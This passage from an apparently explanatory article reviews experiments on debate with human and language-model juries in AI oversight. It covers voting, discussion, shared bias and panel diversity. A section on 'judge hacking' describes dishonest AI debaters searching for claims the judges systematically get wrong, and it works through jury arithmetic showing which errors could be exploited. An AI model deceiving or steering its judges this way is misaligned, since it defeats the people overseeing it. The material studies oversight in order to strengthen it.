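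The final scores are less impressive. The debate group started 10 points behind the adviser group and ended 9 points ahead, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, a 9-point gap could easily be chance. Among those who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

A third group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same development. They scored 58.4%, nearly the same as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over. However, the score was not significantly above 50%, and it was only 8 points higher than this group's score on a different question before the debate.

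### What voting added

To test voting, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. Plain majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Those gains of 19 points come from the debate, since both the "before" and "after" figures are based on group votes. Voting itself seems to have added a few points when groups are compared with individuals, who scored between 54% and 63% after the debate in the three experiments that supplied the groups. Weighting votes by confidence added 2.8 points to the plain vote, a difference of two groups out of 72.

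The results also show the limit that the jury arithmetic predicts.

| Groups of three | Weighted vote right before the debate | Weighted vote right after |
|---|---|---|
| Most members began with the true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Most members began with the false general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

Where a false belief was common, the debate helped a great deal, but the vote stayed below 50%. A team that knew only the 65.3% average would trust these groups too much on topics where their members shared a misconception.

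Discussion did no better. In one experiment, two to four people talked for 3–10 minutes after the debate, with a coordinator to keep the conversation balanced. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards. In another, a person exchanged messages with two language models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change. A team that has already shown its experts both sides could save them time by collecting votes without a meeting.

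Weighting by confidence is riskier. It helped slightly here, where confident people were more often right, but in the detective study they weren't. Before a team gives confident experts a bigger vote, it should check whether its own confident experts have been right more often on claims that have since been settled.

### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so a debate could add little useful information and might lead them to wrong answers.

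To study shared bias, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the false general belief and others to hold the true one, and put them on panels of three or seven. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any method. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%.

On panels of seven that combined different models with different invented personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of identical models, accuracy fell slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant. The difference seems to come from which minorities gave way to the majority.

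| Judges in the minority who switched during discussion (panels of seven) | Identical models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Held the true belief and gave it up | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Held the false belief and gave it up | 8.6% | 27.8% |

On panels of identical models, a judge with the true belief was about twice as likely to give in as one with the false belief. On mixed panels, the judge with the false belief was more likely to give in. This is some of the most direct evidence that diversity helps judges correct one another. However, the mixed panels differed in both model and personality, so the experiment can't show which mattered, and the researchers did not test voting on mixed panels. The judges were also told to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A judge that held out may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

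### When agents look for the panel's blind spots

All these accuracy figures are averages over questions that the researchers chose, but a debater might steer a dispute towards a claim that the judge gets wrong. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that the paper recommends juries as a possible defence and puts more emphasis on the worst claim a debater can reach than on the average one.

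A calculation shows why a jury might work and when it wouldn't. Suppose a debater can steer a dispute to any of 10,000 claims, and each judge is wrong about 1% of them.

| Panel | Claims that the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| One judge | 100 |
| Three judges with independent errors | about 3 |
| Seven judges with independent errors | 0.003 on average |
| Seven judges who share 20 of their errors | at least 20 |

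A panel of three independent judges is almost never wrong about a claim picked at random, but a debater that can search all 10,000 claims will still find about three that the panel gets wrong. With seven independent judges, there would probably be none. If the seven share 20 errors, the debater can exploit all 20, and adding similar judges would not remove them. The panel's size therefore matters much less than whether the judges make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this defence, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims the judges would get wrong.

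An alternative to the jury is to make the debate itself tolerate some wrong verdicts. The protocol in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the human errs on at most a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One agent defends a statement and the other attacks it, and the attacker may tamper with some of the human's answers. This is presumably meant to make the defender avoid arguments that depend on any single answer. The post calls for assumptions about people that experiments can check, and a team could test the assumed error rate by measuring how often its experts err on settled claims. But the error rate would have to be low on the questions the human is asked in the debate, which an agent may have influenced.

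### Choosing judges who err in different places

Judges who err independently can be more accurate as a panel than individually better judges who make the same mistakes. Suppose three engineers are each right 80% of the time and always err on the same claims, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. If the team replaces two of them with people who are each right only 75% of the time, but all three panelists now err independently, the majority is right about 86% of the time. The replacements would improve the panel as long as each was right more than two-thirds of the time.

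It is hard to know which judges' errors overlap. Laddha and colleagues point out that building the least correlated panel requires knowing which items each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that when a new claim comes in. A team can only estimate the overlap from past claims. It could give candidate judges the same 100 settled claims and count, for each pair, how many both got wrong. Two judges who are each wrong on 20 should share about 4 errors if they err independently. If they share 15, the second judge adds little to the first.

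The settled claims should include cases where the team suspects a shared bias, such as failures that followed an update but had another cause. Job titles are a weaker guide to who shares a bias, because a database specialist and a network specialist may have learned the same rule about updates from the same manual, and two database specialists from different companies may have learned different rules.

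A more diverse panel of judges addresses only some of the problems with human verdicts. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. If none of the judges can read the log, a more varied panel will disagree more often, which at least warns the team, but it won't find out when the errors began. The record should then show the split and leave every source's reputation unchanged, since a two-to-one vote among people who are guessing doesn't justify lowering anyone's reputation.
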